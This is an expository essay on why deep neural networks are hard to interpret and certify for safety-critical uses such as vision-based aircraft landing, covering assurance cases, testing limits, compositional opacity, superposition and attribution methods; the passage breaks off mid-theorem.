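# Obstacles to interpreting deep neural networks for safety-critical use

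## What must be known about a neural network before lives depend on it?

A deep neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers fitted to examples rather than from rules written by an engineer. Such networks already analyse road scenes for cars and scans for radiologists, and engineers would like to use them for more tasks in which an error can kill. Someone must first argue that the network will behave safely. Interpretability, the research field that tries to explain how and why a network produces its outputs, might supply part of that argument. The argument is hard to make because deep networks' layered computation is difficult to read, their training favours smooth patterns over sharp ones, and they come with no proof that a small change to the input will leave the output unchanged.

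### A network that looks for a runway

One example is a landing aid in which a camera on an aircraft photographs the approach, a neural network marks the four corners of the runway in the image, and ordinary geometry calculates the aircraft's position from those points and the runway's known dimensions. *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*, from the Airbus research unit Acubed, gives the motive for such a system: an aircraft that is to land itself almost anywhere cannot rely on every airport having navigation equipment.

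Vision-based landing leaves little room for error. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) trained a network for this task. They note that the runway may be less than ten pixels wide from several kilometres away, and that an error of more than two pixels can put the estimated position off by hundreds of metres. On test images, the network's median error was 1.9 pixels, but its mean error was 4.4 because of larger errors on a tail of images where the runway was obscured or partly out of frame.

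Neural networks that guide aircraft landings have been tested in flight. In *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) describe two flights and eighteen approaches in Florida for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They report that the system performed well and that its developers understood the failures.

Such a network has to work only within its operational design domain, the set of conditions under which its makers seek approval for the system to operate. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) defines one for a public collection of runway images. The aircraft is between 280 and 6,000 metres short of the threshold, no more than 3 degrees to either side of the centreline, and on a descent path of 1.8 to 5.2 degrees. The weather is good, and the runway has painted threshold stripes. The maximum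 bank angle falls from 30 degrees far from the runway to 10 degrees close to it.

### Layers, weights and training

A network is a chain of simple steps called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and usually passes each sum through a fixed function. The multipliers in those sums are the weights. The fixed function is commonly ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, give an example small enough to work by hand, with two inputs (x₁, x₂) and two output scores (y₁, y₂):

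- z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂) and z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂)
- y₁ = z₃ and y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

For inputs of 2 and 1, the first layer gives 3 and 1. The second gives 6 and 0, because −3 + 2 is negative and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The scores are 6 and −12, and if each score stands for a class, the higher one decides the answer. ReLU never returns a negative number, so y₁ cannot fall below zero and y₂ cannot rise above it. The first class therefore never scores lower than the second, whatever the input. A reader can prove this about infinitely many inputs by studying these lines for a minute, but nobody can do that by eye for the landing network, which carries 384 numbers for each of 256 patches of the image.

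Nor does anybody choose the weights of a real network. Engineers supply examples with the right answers attached, and a loss function that turns the gap between the network's answer and the right one into a single number. Training by gradient descent then works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

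new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

The computer repeats this many times. The shipped product contains the resulting weights, but not the loss function or any record of why each weight has its value.

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the network gives a wrong answer. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard photograph in which turning one pixel green changes the network's output from "red light" to "green light". Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that such changes rarely occur by chance, but that the problem does not require an attacker. They treat adversarial examples as the worst case of noisy input.

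The worst-case damage depends on the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. If the constant is L, moving the input a distance d moves the output by at most L × d. In the small network above, raising the first input from 2 to 2.1 changes the second score from −12 to −12.8. The output change is eight times the input change, so the constant is at least 8. The magnification comes from the weights, because ReLU never magnifies a change.

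### The argument regulators want, and the missing trace

An assurance case, or safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, lay one out as a tree. An argument splits the top claim into smaller claims, and splits those in turn, until each claim rests on a piece of evidence. For the landing aid, the top claim might be that guidance is acceptably safe within the stated domain. Two claims below it could be that dangerous position errors are rare enough and that a separate monitor catches most of those that occur. Evidence about a network tends to support claims near the bottom of the tree. For example, a proof that small changes to one particular image do no harm supports a claim about that image, but as Zhao and colleagues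 say, it cannot by itself justify a claim about the whole system.

For conventional software, much of the evidence is traceability. As Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) describe in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, engineers refine a broad requirement into low-level ones, detailed enough that a programmer needs no further information to write the code. They then put each low-level requirement's number in a comment above the function that fulfils it. This helps them find functions with no requirement, which may do something nobody wanted, and requirements with no function, which somebody probably forgot.

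With a neural network, the chain breaks at the low-level requirements. Aravantinos and Diehl attribute this to the kind of task rather than to networks themselves. Engineers use a network when they have failed to split a task such as "find the runway corners" into steps precise enough to program. The weights cannot replace those missing steps. Cofer (2023), in slides for the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, points out that layers, neurons and weights do not represent design choices that anyone could trace to a specific requirement. He also rules out another standard check, structural coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. Almost any image exercises nearly all of a network, so a few tests reach 100% coverage and reveal very little.

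Aravantinos and Diehl suggest tracing requirements to whatever determines the weights: the training data, the design of the layers and the training settings. They acknowledge that if the requirement is to recognise obstacles in towns, every photograph in the set shows a town, so tracing the requirement to all of them justifies none in particular. They therefore propose dividing the domain into parts, such as roundabouts and one-way streets, and tracing each image to a part. This helps an assessor spot gaps in the data but does not show which rule the training extracted from it, which the assessor of a landing system would most like to know. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), learned systems in aviation have so far fitted the existing process only in selected applications and only up to level C, two steps below the strictest.

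### Why nobody can simply test it

If the rule is out of reach, one could fly the aircraft and count failures. For large transport aircraft the target is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Suppose failures arrive at a constant rate λ. The chance of getting through T hours without one is then exp(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, the test must last so long that a system sitting exactly at the limit would have had only a 5% chance of surviving it:

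exp(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3.0 / 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours

A test of about 3 billion flight hours would take one aircraft, flying day and night, roughly 342,000 years. The world's airlines make about forty million flights a year. If each lasted two hours and every aircraft carried the same network, the test would still take more than 37 years. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

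The argument that testing cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software predates deep learning. Butler and Finelli made it at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, they calculated that running a single copy until its first failure would take 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Running ten thousand copies at once would still take 114 years. Fixing bugs during testing does not solve the problem. Extrapolating from failure data on six real programs, they estimated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

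Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion using Bayesian probability. An observer with no prior opinion who has watched a program run for some period without failure can give only even odds that it will run as long again without failing. They also noted that the civil aviation figure formally excluded software faults, and thought it unreasonable to exempt software when engineers quantify every other risk. The target of one failure in a billion hours is not excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

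Much faster computers make simulating the three billion hours more practical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that simulation has moved the limits, and say that they never meant to set a fixed one. But they argue that doubt remains about whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the program that marks the answers is correct. For a neural network that processes camera images, the test equipment is an image generator. Bougacha and colleagues added flight simulators partly because they found that the virtual globes they used could not produce clouds or changing weather.

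Testing is enough when engineers can check every input. Christensen and colleagues did this for small collision-avoidance networks with few input variables. They ran the network at every point on a grid of input values and stored a correction wherever it was wrong. Images have too many possible values for such a grid. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size Valentin and colleagues use, consists of 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values.

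Most of the confidence must therefore come from sources other than testing. Littlewood and Strigini point out that anyone who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours, but will test for only a thousand, must essentially believe in those odds before the test begins. In their safety case, Zhao and colleagues justify such a belief with evidence about how engineers built, trained and verified the network, then add operating experience. Knowledge of a network's inner workings could also help justify the initial belief. However, Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses meant to show that accidents are very improbable are "so often wrong".

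### Three meanings of "interpretability"

People use "interpretability" for at least three things. The first is explaining one decision, such as which parts of a photograph moved the estimated corner to the left. Balduzzi and colleagues drew heat maps of this kind for individual approaches. The second is describing the internal steps by which the network turns any photograph into four corners. Kwiatkowska and Zhang prefer to call the first "explainability" and the second "interpretability", but they add that the two terms are often swapped in the literature. The third is giving users an account they can act on. A 2021 report by the European aviation regulator and the company Daedalean, summarised by Aviation Today (2021), defines separate roles for explainability depending on who needs it.

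An assurance argument can use each of these to support different claims. A description of the mechanism applies most widely. If it is faithful, meaning that it matches what the network computes, it can support a claim about untested inputs, as the reading of the six-line network did. Valentin and colleagues consider a full description of this kind out of reach for modern networks, so in practice the argument would have to rest on a partial one.

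An explanation of a single decision is useful because it can undermine a safety claim. If the heat map highlights a car park beside the runway, the engineers have a problem regardless of the test score. A hundred sensible heat maps would support the claim much less than that one weakens it, because each explains only one decision.

An explanation given to the pilot supports claims about the pilot, such as that he or she will notice bad guidance and take over, but it does not show that the guidance itself is good. The pilot also has little time to use it, because a jet on approach at about 70 metres per second crosses the whole domain of Bougacha and colleagues in about 80 seconds.

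### Three obstacles

Compositional opacity is the difficulty of saying what a network computes when its output comes from many simple layers applied one after another. The phrase is a descriptive label, not an established technical term. Each step in the landing network is simple arithmetic, but the network is hard to interpret because there are so many steps and each layer works on the mixtures produced by the previous one. Interpretability researchers study this problem.

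Spectral bias, a concept from learning theory, is the tendency of networks to learn the slowly varying (low-frequency) parts of a function before the rapidly varying (high-frequency) ones. A function varies rapidly where a small change in the input changes the output a lot. This tendency toward smoothness is unwelcome where a collision-avoidance network has to switch from "turn left" to "turn right" across a thin boundary between two nearly identical encounters.

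Verification researchers, who use computation to prove or refute properties of trained networks, are concerned about the lack of certified robustness. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no input change below a stated size alters the output beyond a stated tolerance. Ordinary training does not provide this guarantee. Even where it exists, it shows only that an answer is stable, not that it is right. Brau and colleagues point out that if a model is confidently wrong about an image, the guarantee ensures that it stays confidently wrong about every nearby image.

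*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020 and found that researchers mainly studied robustness, explainability and verification separately. Some proposals combine them. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), for example, suggests using interpretability to find the components that make a network fail certification, so that engineers can repair only those components.

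It is unclear whether each obstacle blocks understanding or something else that safety needs, such as stability. A verifier could in principle prove that a network is stable even if nobody could explain how it works. A simple linear classifier is readable by anyone, and its safety margin has an exact formula, but a very small disturbance may still change its answer.

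## Why does stacking simple layers make a network hard to read?

With a trained network's file and enough time, an engineer can print every weight and follow any one photograph through the layers using only multiplication, addition and a check for negative numbers. The engineer also wants a statement about all the photographs the aircraft may meet, short enough for a person to hold in mind. Compositional opacity means that the stacked layers do not supply such a statement, even though every step can be inspected.

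Printing a network's weights is of limited help in understanding it, because different lists of weights can describe the same function. A neuron is a single unit in a layer that computes a weighted sum and applies ReLU to it. If two neurons in a layer swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function. A layer of ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so two lists for the same function can look nothing alike.

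### Folding a line ten times

A standard example of what stacking can do comes from Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*. Its building block is the tent function, which takes a number between 0 and 1 and needs two ReLUs:

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2)

The second ReLU returns zero until x = 1/2, so the graph climbs from 0 to 1 with slope 2. After that, the second term lowers the slope to −2, and the graph returns to 0. Because the output also lies between 0 and 1, it can go straight into another copy of T. As x moves from 0 to 1/2, the first copy's output rises from 0 to 1, so the second copy produces a complete tent. As x moves from 1/2 to 1, the first copy's output falls back to 0, and the second copy produces another tent beside the first. Each further copy doubles the number of tents.

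| Copies of T | ReLUs used | Straight pieces | Teeth | Slopes | Minimum ReLUs in one hidden layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | ±2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | ±4 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 4 | ±8 | 7 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 512 | ±1,024 | 1,023 |

The last column follows a formula in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026). A network with only one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) outputs a sum of separate ReLUs, each of which can bend the graph at a single place. Ten copies of T bend the graph at 1,023 places, so such a network needs at least 1,023 ReLUs to match what the deep one does with 20. Telgarsky gives the general rule that adding a function with k pieces to one with l pieces gives at most k + l pieces, while feeding one into the other can give k × l. This is because the outputs of a single straight piece of the inner function may pass through every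 piece of the outer one.

A flat network needs many neurons even to approximate the ten-fold tent, which alternates between 0 and 1 at 1,024 evenly spaced points. A flat network with 127 ReLUs has at most 128 pieces, so by Telgarsky's bound it must put at least a sixth of those points on the wrong side of 1/2. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) proves a broader version. For every whole number k, there is a network with roughly k³ layers and a fixed number of neurons per layer that any k-layer network needs on the order of 2ᵏ neurons to approximate well.

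Starting from x = 0.3, the ten copies return 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.8. Starting from 0.3001, the tenth value is 0.6976. Changing the input by 0.0001 therefore changes the output by 0.1024, which is 1,024 times as much and matches the function's Lipschitz constant. These 20 ReLUs show all three obstacles. Nobody can understand the function piece by piece, it oscillates so fast that ordinary training would be slow to learn it, and it greatly magnifies small input changes.

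The ten-fold tent is an unfair example in one respect, because it has a short description. Applying T ten times to x gives the same result as applying T once to the fractional part of 512x. For x = 0.3, 512x is 153.6, its fractional part is 0.6, and T(0.6) is 0.8. This shortcut exists because all ten copies of T are identical. If the peak of each copy were in a slightly different place, there would still be 1,024 pieces, but they would have unequal widths and slopes, and the obvious summary would be the ten-step calculation itself. Training gives every layer its own weights, so a trained network resembles the uneven version.

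Depth also does not produce complexity by itself. If each copy of T is only 0.4 high, the first copy's output never exceeds 0.4, so every later copy uses only the rising half of its tent, and ten copies give a single tooth about 0.054 high. For the teeth to multiply, the layers must stretch their input as well as fold it. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* shows that depth reduces the number of neurons needed, but at any depth the overall size of the weights must grow exponentially with the number of times the teeth double.

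### How many pieces real networks have

With more than one input, the straight pieces become linear regions, sets of inputs on which the whole network reduces to one linear formula. Which ReLUs are on determines the formula. Near the input (2, 1), for example, the two-input network from the previous section has z₄ off and its other ReLUs on, and substitution gives y₂ = −8x₁ + 4x₂. Inside a region, a network is no harder to read than any other linear formula with the same number of terms. An engineer could go through the regions one at a time if there were only a handful.

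There can be far more than a handful. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) gives a figure that the best choice of weights can always reach. For n₀ inputs and L hidden layers of n neurons each, where n₀ divides n, it is

(n / n₀)^(n₀(L − 1)) × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, n₀)]

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j neurons out of n. With two inputs and ten layers of 20 neurons, this is 10¹⁸ × 211, or about 2 × 10²⁰ regions. The same 200 neurons in a single layer give at most 20,101.

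Carefully chosen weights can make the number of linear regions in a network grow with depth. But *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that, under reasonable assumptions about typical weights, the average number of regions in a given volume of input space has an upper bound that does not depend on depth. With two inputs, the paper's estimate is about half the square of the number of neurons, so 200 neurons should give roughly 20,000 regions whether they are arranged in ten layers or one.

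Hanin and Rolnick then trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and counted regions on flat two-dimensional slices through the input space. The count started near the predicted value, fell slightly, recovered, and never grew exponentially. This held even for tasks that required the network to memorise its training data, which should favour extra regions. They argue that a large count requires a typical neuron to switch on and off repeatedly as the input changes, which takes very steep or very well coordinated slopes. Random weights seldom produce either, and both are hard to reach through gradient descent. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) reports a similar gap, with an estimated 7,000 regions in a network of depth 4 and width 128, against a theoretical upper bound of about 4 × 10¹⁵.

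So the tent function is a poor picture of a typical network. That still doesn't make it practical to read the regions one by one, because Hanin and Rolnick's upper bound on the number of regions has the number of inputs as an exponent. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. For a network with that many inputs and 60 neurons, the bound is 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, regions per unit of volume. This doesn't restrict the count, because 60 neurons that are each on or off have only 2⁶⁰ possible settings. A network with few regions in a slice can still have an enormous number in the full space of images.

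### Neurons that stand for several things

Instead of studying regions, an engineer could try to label individual neurons, one for painted stripes and another for asphalt. This often fails because many neurons in trained networks respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in the space of a layer's activations (the numbers it passes on).

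Suppose a layer of two neurons has to represent three features of an aerial photograph. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

- threshold stripes: (−1, 0)
- a car park: (0.5, 0.87)
- a lake: (0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron's activation rises by the same amount for a car park as for a lake. Someone who inspects only this neuron will conclude that it detects "car park or lake", a strange category that the layer does not need.

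The next layer can still separate the three features. For each feature, it multiplies the activations by that feature's direction, adds up the products and applies ReLU. If the photograph shows only stripes, the sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If it shows stripes and a car park, the activations are (−0.5, 0.87) and the results are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the correct features appear at half strength. If it shows all three, the directions cancel and the activations are (0, 0), the same as for a photograph with none of them.

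The trick therefore works as long as features rarely occur together, and it works better in wide layers. Two directions chosen at random in a space of 384 dimensions, the width of the landing network, typically overlap by about 1/√384, or 0.05, compared with 0.5 in the example. A layer of that width can represent many more than 384 features if it can tolerate small errors. Researchers use dictionary learning to try to undo this packing by rewriting activations as sums of a few items from a large learned set.

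Unlike the folding of the tent function, superposition can occur in a single layer. Stacking compounds it because the next layer builds its own features from the packed activations, including their small errors, and then packs those features too.

### When finding an explanation is itself hard

A computer could read the network instead of a person, but computers have limits too. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) studied how hard it is to count a network's regions in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*. They first had to decide what to count, because the literature contains six conflicting definitions of a region. For one network with six hidden neurons, the count ranges from three to seven depending on the definition.

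The most telling result from Stargalla and colleagues is that checking whether a network has only one region is NP-hard when the network has two or more hidden layers. A network with one region computes a single linear formula, so it has about the shortest description a network can have. With one hidden layer, a computer can check for this quickly. With two or more, a method that was fast on every network would also be fast on a huge family of logic and scheduling puzzles, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Counting regions exactly is harder still, and is already intractable in this sense with one hidden layer. Stargalla and colleagues also show that with two or more hidden layers, under standard assumptions, no fast method can even estimate the count to within an exponential factor.

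A similar argument covers explanations and circuits. With inputs that are 0 or 1, small pieces of a ReLU network can act as logic gates:

- NOT x = 1 − x
- x AND y = ReLU(x + y − 1)
- x OR y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

Stacking simple layers lets a network imitate any logical formula, and deciding whether any inputs make a formula true is NP-hard. Suppose the network imitating a formula returns 0 for a particular input, and an engineer wants the smallest set of that input's values that guarantees the 0. If no input makes the formula true, the answer is the empty set, because the output is always 0. Otherwise, the set must contain at least one value. A fast method for finding these smallest explanations would therefore also decide whether the formula can be true. So would a fast method for finding the smallest circuit that computes the same function as the network, since that circuit is a constant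 0 exactly when no input makes the formula true.

These worst-case results rule out a method that is both fast and correct on every network, but they don't establish whether a particular network is one of the hard ones. Learning has a similar worst-case limit. As Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, a 1986 result shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can learn every function that a small logic circuit computes. Training nevertheless works well on photographs and text, presumably because those tasks are not the worst case. Explaining trained networks may also be easier than the worst case, but nobody has proved that it is.

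The hardness results have modest practical consequences for an assurance case. An engineer needs an answer about one network, so a slow method is good enough if it finishes on that network. The results should, however, make engineers less confident in a fast tool that returns a small circuit without any check. The circuit may be useful, but the method does not guarantee that it is complete or that no smaller one exists.

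### Depth or only size?

Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed at least five properties as the source of opacity: the number of weights, the use of continuous values, nonlinear functions such as ReLU, internal variables with no assigned meaning, and training on successive small batches of examples. One can test each candidate by adding it to a model that everybody finds readable.

Most of these properties do not make a model hard to read on their own. A small decision tree, which is a set of nested if–else rules, is nonlinear but easy to follow. A linear formula with three terms uses continuous values and is also clear. A simple rule stays clear when two inputs are replaced with a new quantity calculated from them, as body-mass index replaces height and weight. Size does make a model hard to read, because nobody can follow a decision tree with a million branches. Training in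 batches creates a separate problem. Even when a model has only two weights and anyone can see what it does, nobody can tell which of thousands of shuffled examples gave those weights their values. This is close to the traceability problem in the previous section, and reading the finished network would not solve it.

The view that depth matters only because a deep network is large seems right if size means the number of cases a reader must consider, but not if it means the number of weights. Stacking multiplies the cases while only adding weights. For the tent function, the deep version has 20 ReLUs and the flat one at least 1,023, yet the flat one is arguably easier to read, since an engineer can go along the line from left to right and note where each ReLU bends it. Two or three stacked ReLUs are easy to unroll by hand, but with ten stacked copies there are too many cases to work through.

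Pruning 19 of every 20 weights from a network with a million still leaves 50,000, far too many for a person to read. A person needs a much shorter summary, but the shorter a summary is, the more of the network's behaviour it omits or misrepresents.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are more hopeful, arguing in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. The ten-fold tent is a small example that supports this. "Multiply by 512, keep the fraction and apply T once" completely and faithfully describes what the 20 ReLUs do, although none of the weights is 512. If large networks are like that, they are opaque because researchers haven't yet found the explanations. But there may be no short explanation to find if they are more like the tent with uneven peaks.

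### Composition as an aid to reading

People also use composition to make complicated things understandable. A programmer splits a long calculation into functions that each take a few inputs, so a reader can check them one at a time. Danhofer and colleagues argue that deep networks succeed because the tasks they learn have this structure, called compositional sparsity. A function of d inputs is compositionally sparse if it can be broken into steps that each depend on at most a small, fixed number of variables, and the number of steps grows at most polynomially with d.

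To approximate a function of d inputs with this property to within an error ε, a network with one hidden layer may need on the order of ε⁻ᵈ weights, while a deep network whose connections follow the steps needs on the order of d × ε⁻². For ten inputs and an error of 0.1, ignoring constant factors, the shallow network may need ten billion weights and the deep one a thousand. Danhofer and colleagues add that restricting each layer to a few inputs, or exposing intermediate results during training, can make the trained network easier to interpret.

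They also prove that every function a computer can calculate efficiently has this property, because a computer's calculation comes down to logic gates with only a few inputs each. Sparse steps let a person check each step, but they do not ensure that the person can say what the steps do together. An encryption routine, for example, runs quickly and breaks down into tiny steps, but its designers chose those steps so that nobody would see a pattern in the result. The ten-fold tent is another example, even though it is as sparse as a function can be, with one variable going into each step.

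Poggio (2026), in *A Perspective*, grants that the sparse steps may not be explicit in the trained network, and that training often needs a dense, oversized network to find a sparse solution at all. Poggio predicts that most of the feed-forward weights in a transformer, the design behind current language models, should be removable with little loss of accuracy, and that the number that must remain should depend on how many variables each step uses, not on the layer's width. Others can test this prediction, and Poggio cites early evidence that some language models tolerate the removal of up to 99% of their weights.

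Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, tested directly whether trained classifiers come apart into smaller pieces. They made one copy of the network for each class, froze the weights, and trained a mask that switched off neurons the copy could do without. They then recombined the copies by letting the highest score decide. To pass, the recombined network had to satisfy three conditions:

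- It disagreed with the original on at most 10% of borderline inputs, the fifth of the data on which the original's top two scores were closest.
- No two copies overlapped by more than half, counting the neurons they shared as a fraction of all the neurons that either used.
- Every copy lost at least 30% of its neurons.

A small language transformer that sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 categories passed. The recombined network disagreed with the original on 5.2% of borderline inputs, and the largest overlap between two copies was 36%. The same kind of transformer, sorting news stories into four topics, failed with 21% disagreement.

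Even the pass is weaker evidence of separate parts than it looks. Each copy kept half of its neurons. Two random halves would share a quarter of all neurons and together cover three quarters, an overlap of 33%, so the masks were about as distinct as random ones. This rules out the copies all being the same subnetwork, but it does not show that the transformer stores each category in a separate part.

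Lee and colleagues also tested two image classifiers, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, on small photographs in ten classes. Both failed in every configuration. The masks either kept the copies apart but changed too many borderline answers, or preserved the answers but left the copies almost identical. They infer that vision models spread the information about a class over features that other classes also use, whereas language transformers keep it in sparser, class-specific parts. If so, a landing network would be harder to take apart, but the contrast rests on one pass and one failure for language and a single collection of photographs for vision.

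## How well do current methods explain a trained network?

Engineers often need to explain a network that has already been trained without explanation in mind. Researchers call this kind of explanation post hoc. Some methods score each pixel of one photograph, while others try to recover the network's internal steps.

### From slopes to integrated gradients

An attribution is a score for how much one part of the input contributed to an output. For the landing network, each pixel would get a score for its effect on an output such as the horizontal position of one runway corner. A heat map shows these scores as colours.

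The simplest score is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each input. Near the input (2, 1), the small network from the first section computes y₂ = −8x₁ + 4x₂, so the gradient is −8 for x₁ and 4 for x₂. Inside the linear region around that input, these slopes fully describe how the output changes, but outside it they may be useless. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) notes that such explanations are only as valid as the local linear approximation behind them.

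Gradients can miss the importance of an input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows this with a single ReLU, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x increases from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, then stays constant. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, even though the output depends only on x.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along a straight line. The line starts at a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image, and ends at the actual input x:

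score of xᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 0, the slope in the one-ReLU example is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

When a function has two variables, integrated gradients has to divide the credit between them. Suppose the function is f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). All along the straight line from baseline to input, x₁ is the smaller number, so the slopes are 1 and 0 and the scores are 1 and 0. The Shapley value, on which the popular method SHAP is based, instead switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the changes.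 Whichever input switches second raises the minimum from 0 to 1, so each gets 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

Integrated gradients scores depend just as much on the baseline, the input where the method's path starts. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a baseline where the output is near zero, but for a network that computes min(x₁, x₂), both (0, 0) and (4, 0) meet that condition. On the straight path from (4, 0) to the input (1, 3), x₁ falls from 4 to 1 while x₂ rises from 0 to 3, and they cross two-thirds of the way along. The output equals x₂ before the crossing and x₁ after it, so x₁ scores −3 × 1/3 = −1 and x₂ scores 3 × 2/3 = 2. The scores still add up to 1, but x₁ has a negative score even though raising x₁ at (1, 3) would raise the output.

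Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a bad attribution from a misbehaving network or an unnatural test image, so they listed properties that a good attribution should have and used them to choose their method, integrated gradients. They proved that it is the only method of its family that treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the family of methods and the path in advance.

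### Heat maps of random networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers in stages, from the output back to the input, and redrew the heat map at each stage. A map that explains the network should change as the network loses its learned weights.

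Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU. Its maps hardly changed as layers were randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost at once. The outline survives because the formula multiplies each slope by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the photograph remains visible whatever the slopes are.

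In another experiment, they shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. These networks scored above 95% on the training images and no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise digits.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticise the weight test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They show that a method that outputs pure noise passes easily, because two noise maps never resemble each other. They also argue that a faithful map should partly survive when the later layers are randomised. If the untouched early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the later layers can't either. When the researchers blurred patches of the image and compared the map's scores with the change in the network's output, guided backpropagation clearly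 beat both plain and integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation also passed a modified randomisation test in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), which used artificial tasks where the relevant object was known.

The results of tests that blur patches of an image also depend on the tester's choices. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, notes that these include the size of the patches, what replaces them, and whether the tester tracks the predicted class or the correct one. I would therefore not rank the methods by any one of these tests. The critics' objections do not undermine the warning against judging heat maps by eye. A map that traces the edges of a runway looks reassuring, even though an edge detector would trace the same edges.

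### What a score leaves open

A complete attribution can't tell an engineer whether brightening a patch of the photograph would move the estimated corner left or right. When a function has a single input, completeness forces that input's score to equal f(x) − f(x′), which doesn't determine the slope at x. For the tent function from the previous section and a baseline of 0, the inputs 0.3 and 0.7 both score 0.6, but raising the input raises the output at 0.3 and lowers it at 0.7.

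Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version under these assumptions:

- The method is complete. It is also linear, meaning that if the output is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both conditions.
- The input of interest can vary across a window around its current value, and the baseline gives some weight to values just beyond that window.
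- The models under consideration include every function that has a chosen behaviour inside the window and continues outside it in two linear pieces. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this.

Now take any two behaviours inside the window, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls", and any rule that chooses between them using only the score. The theorem bounds how well the rule does across all the models:

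specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

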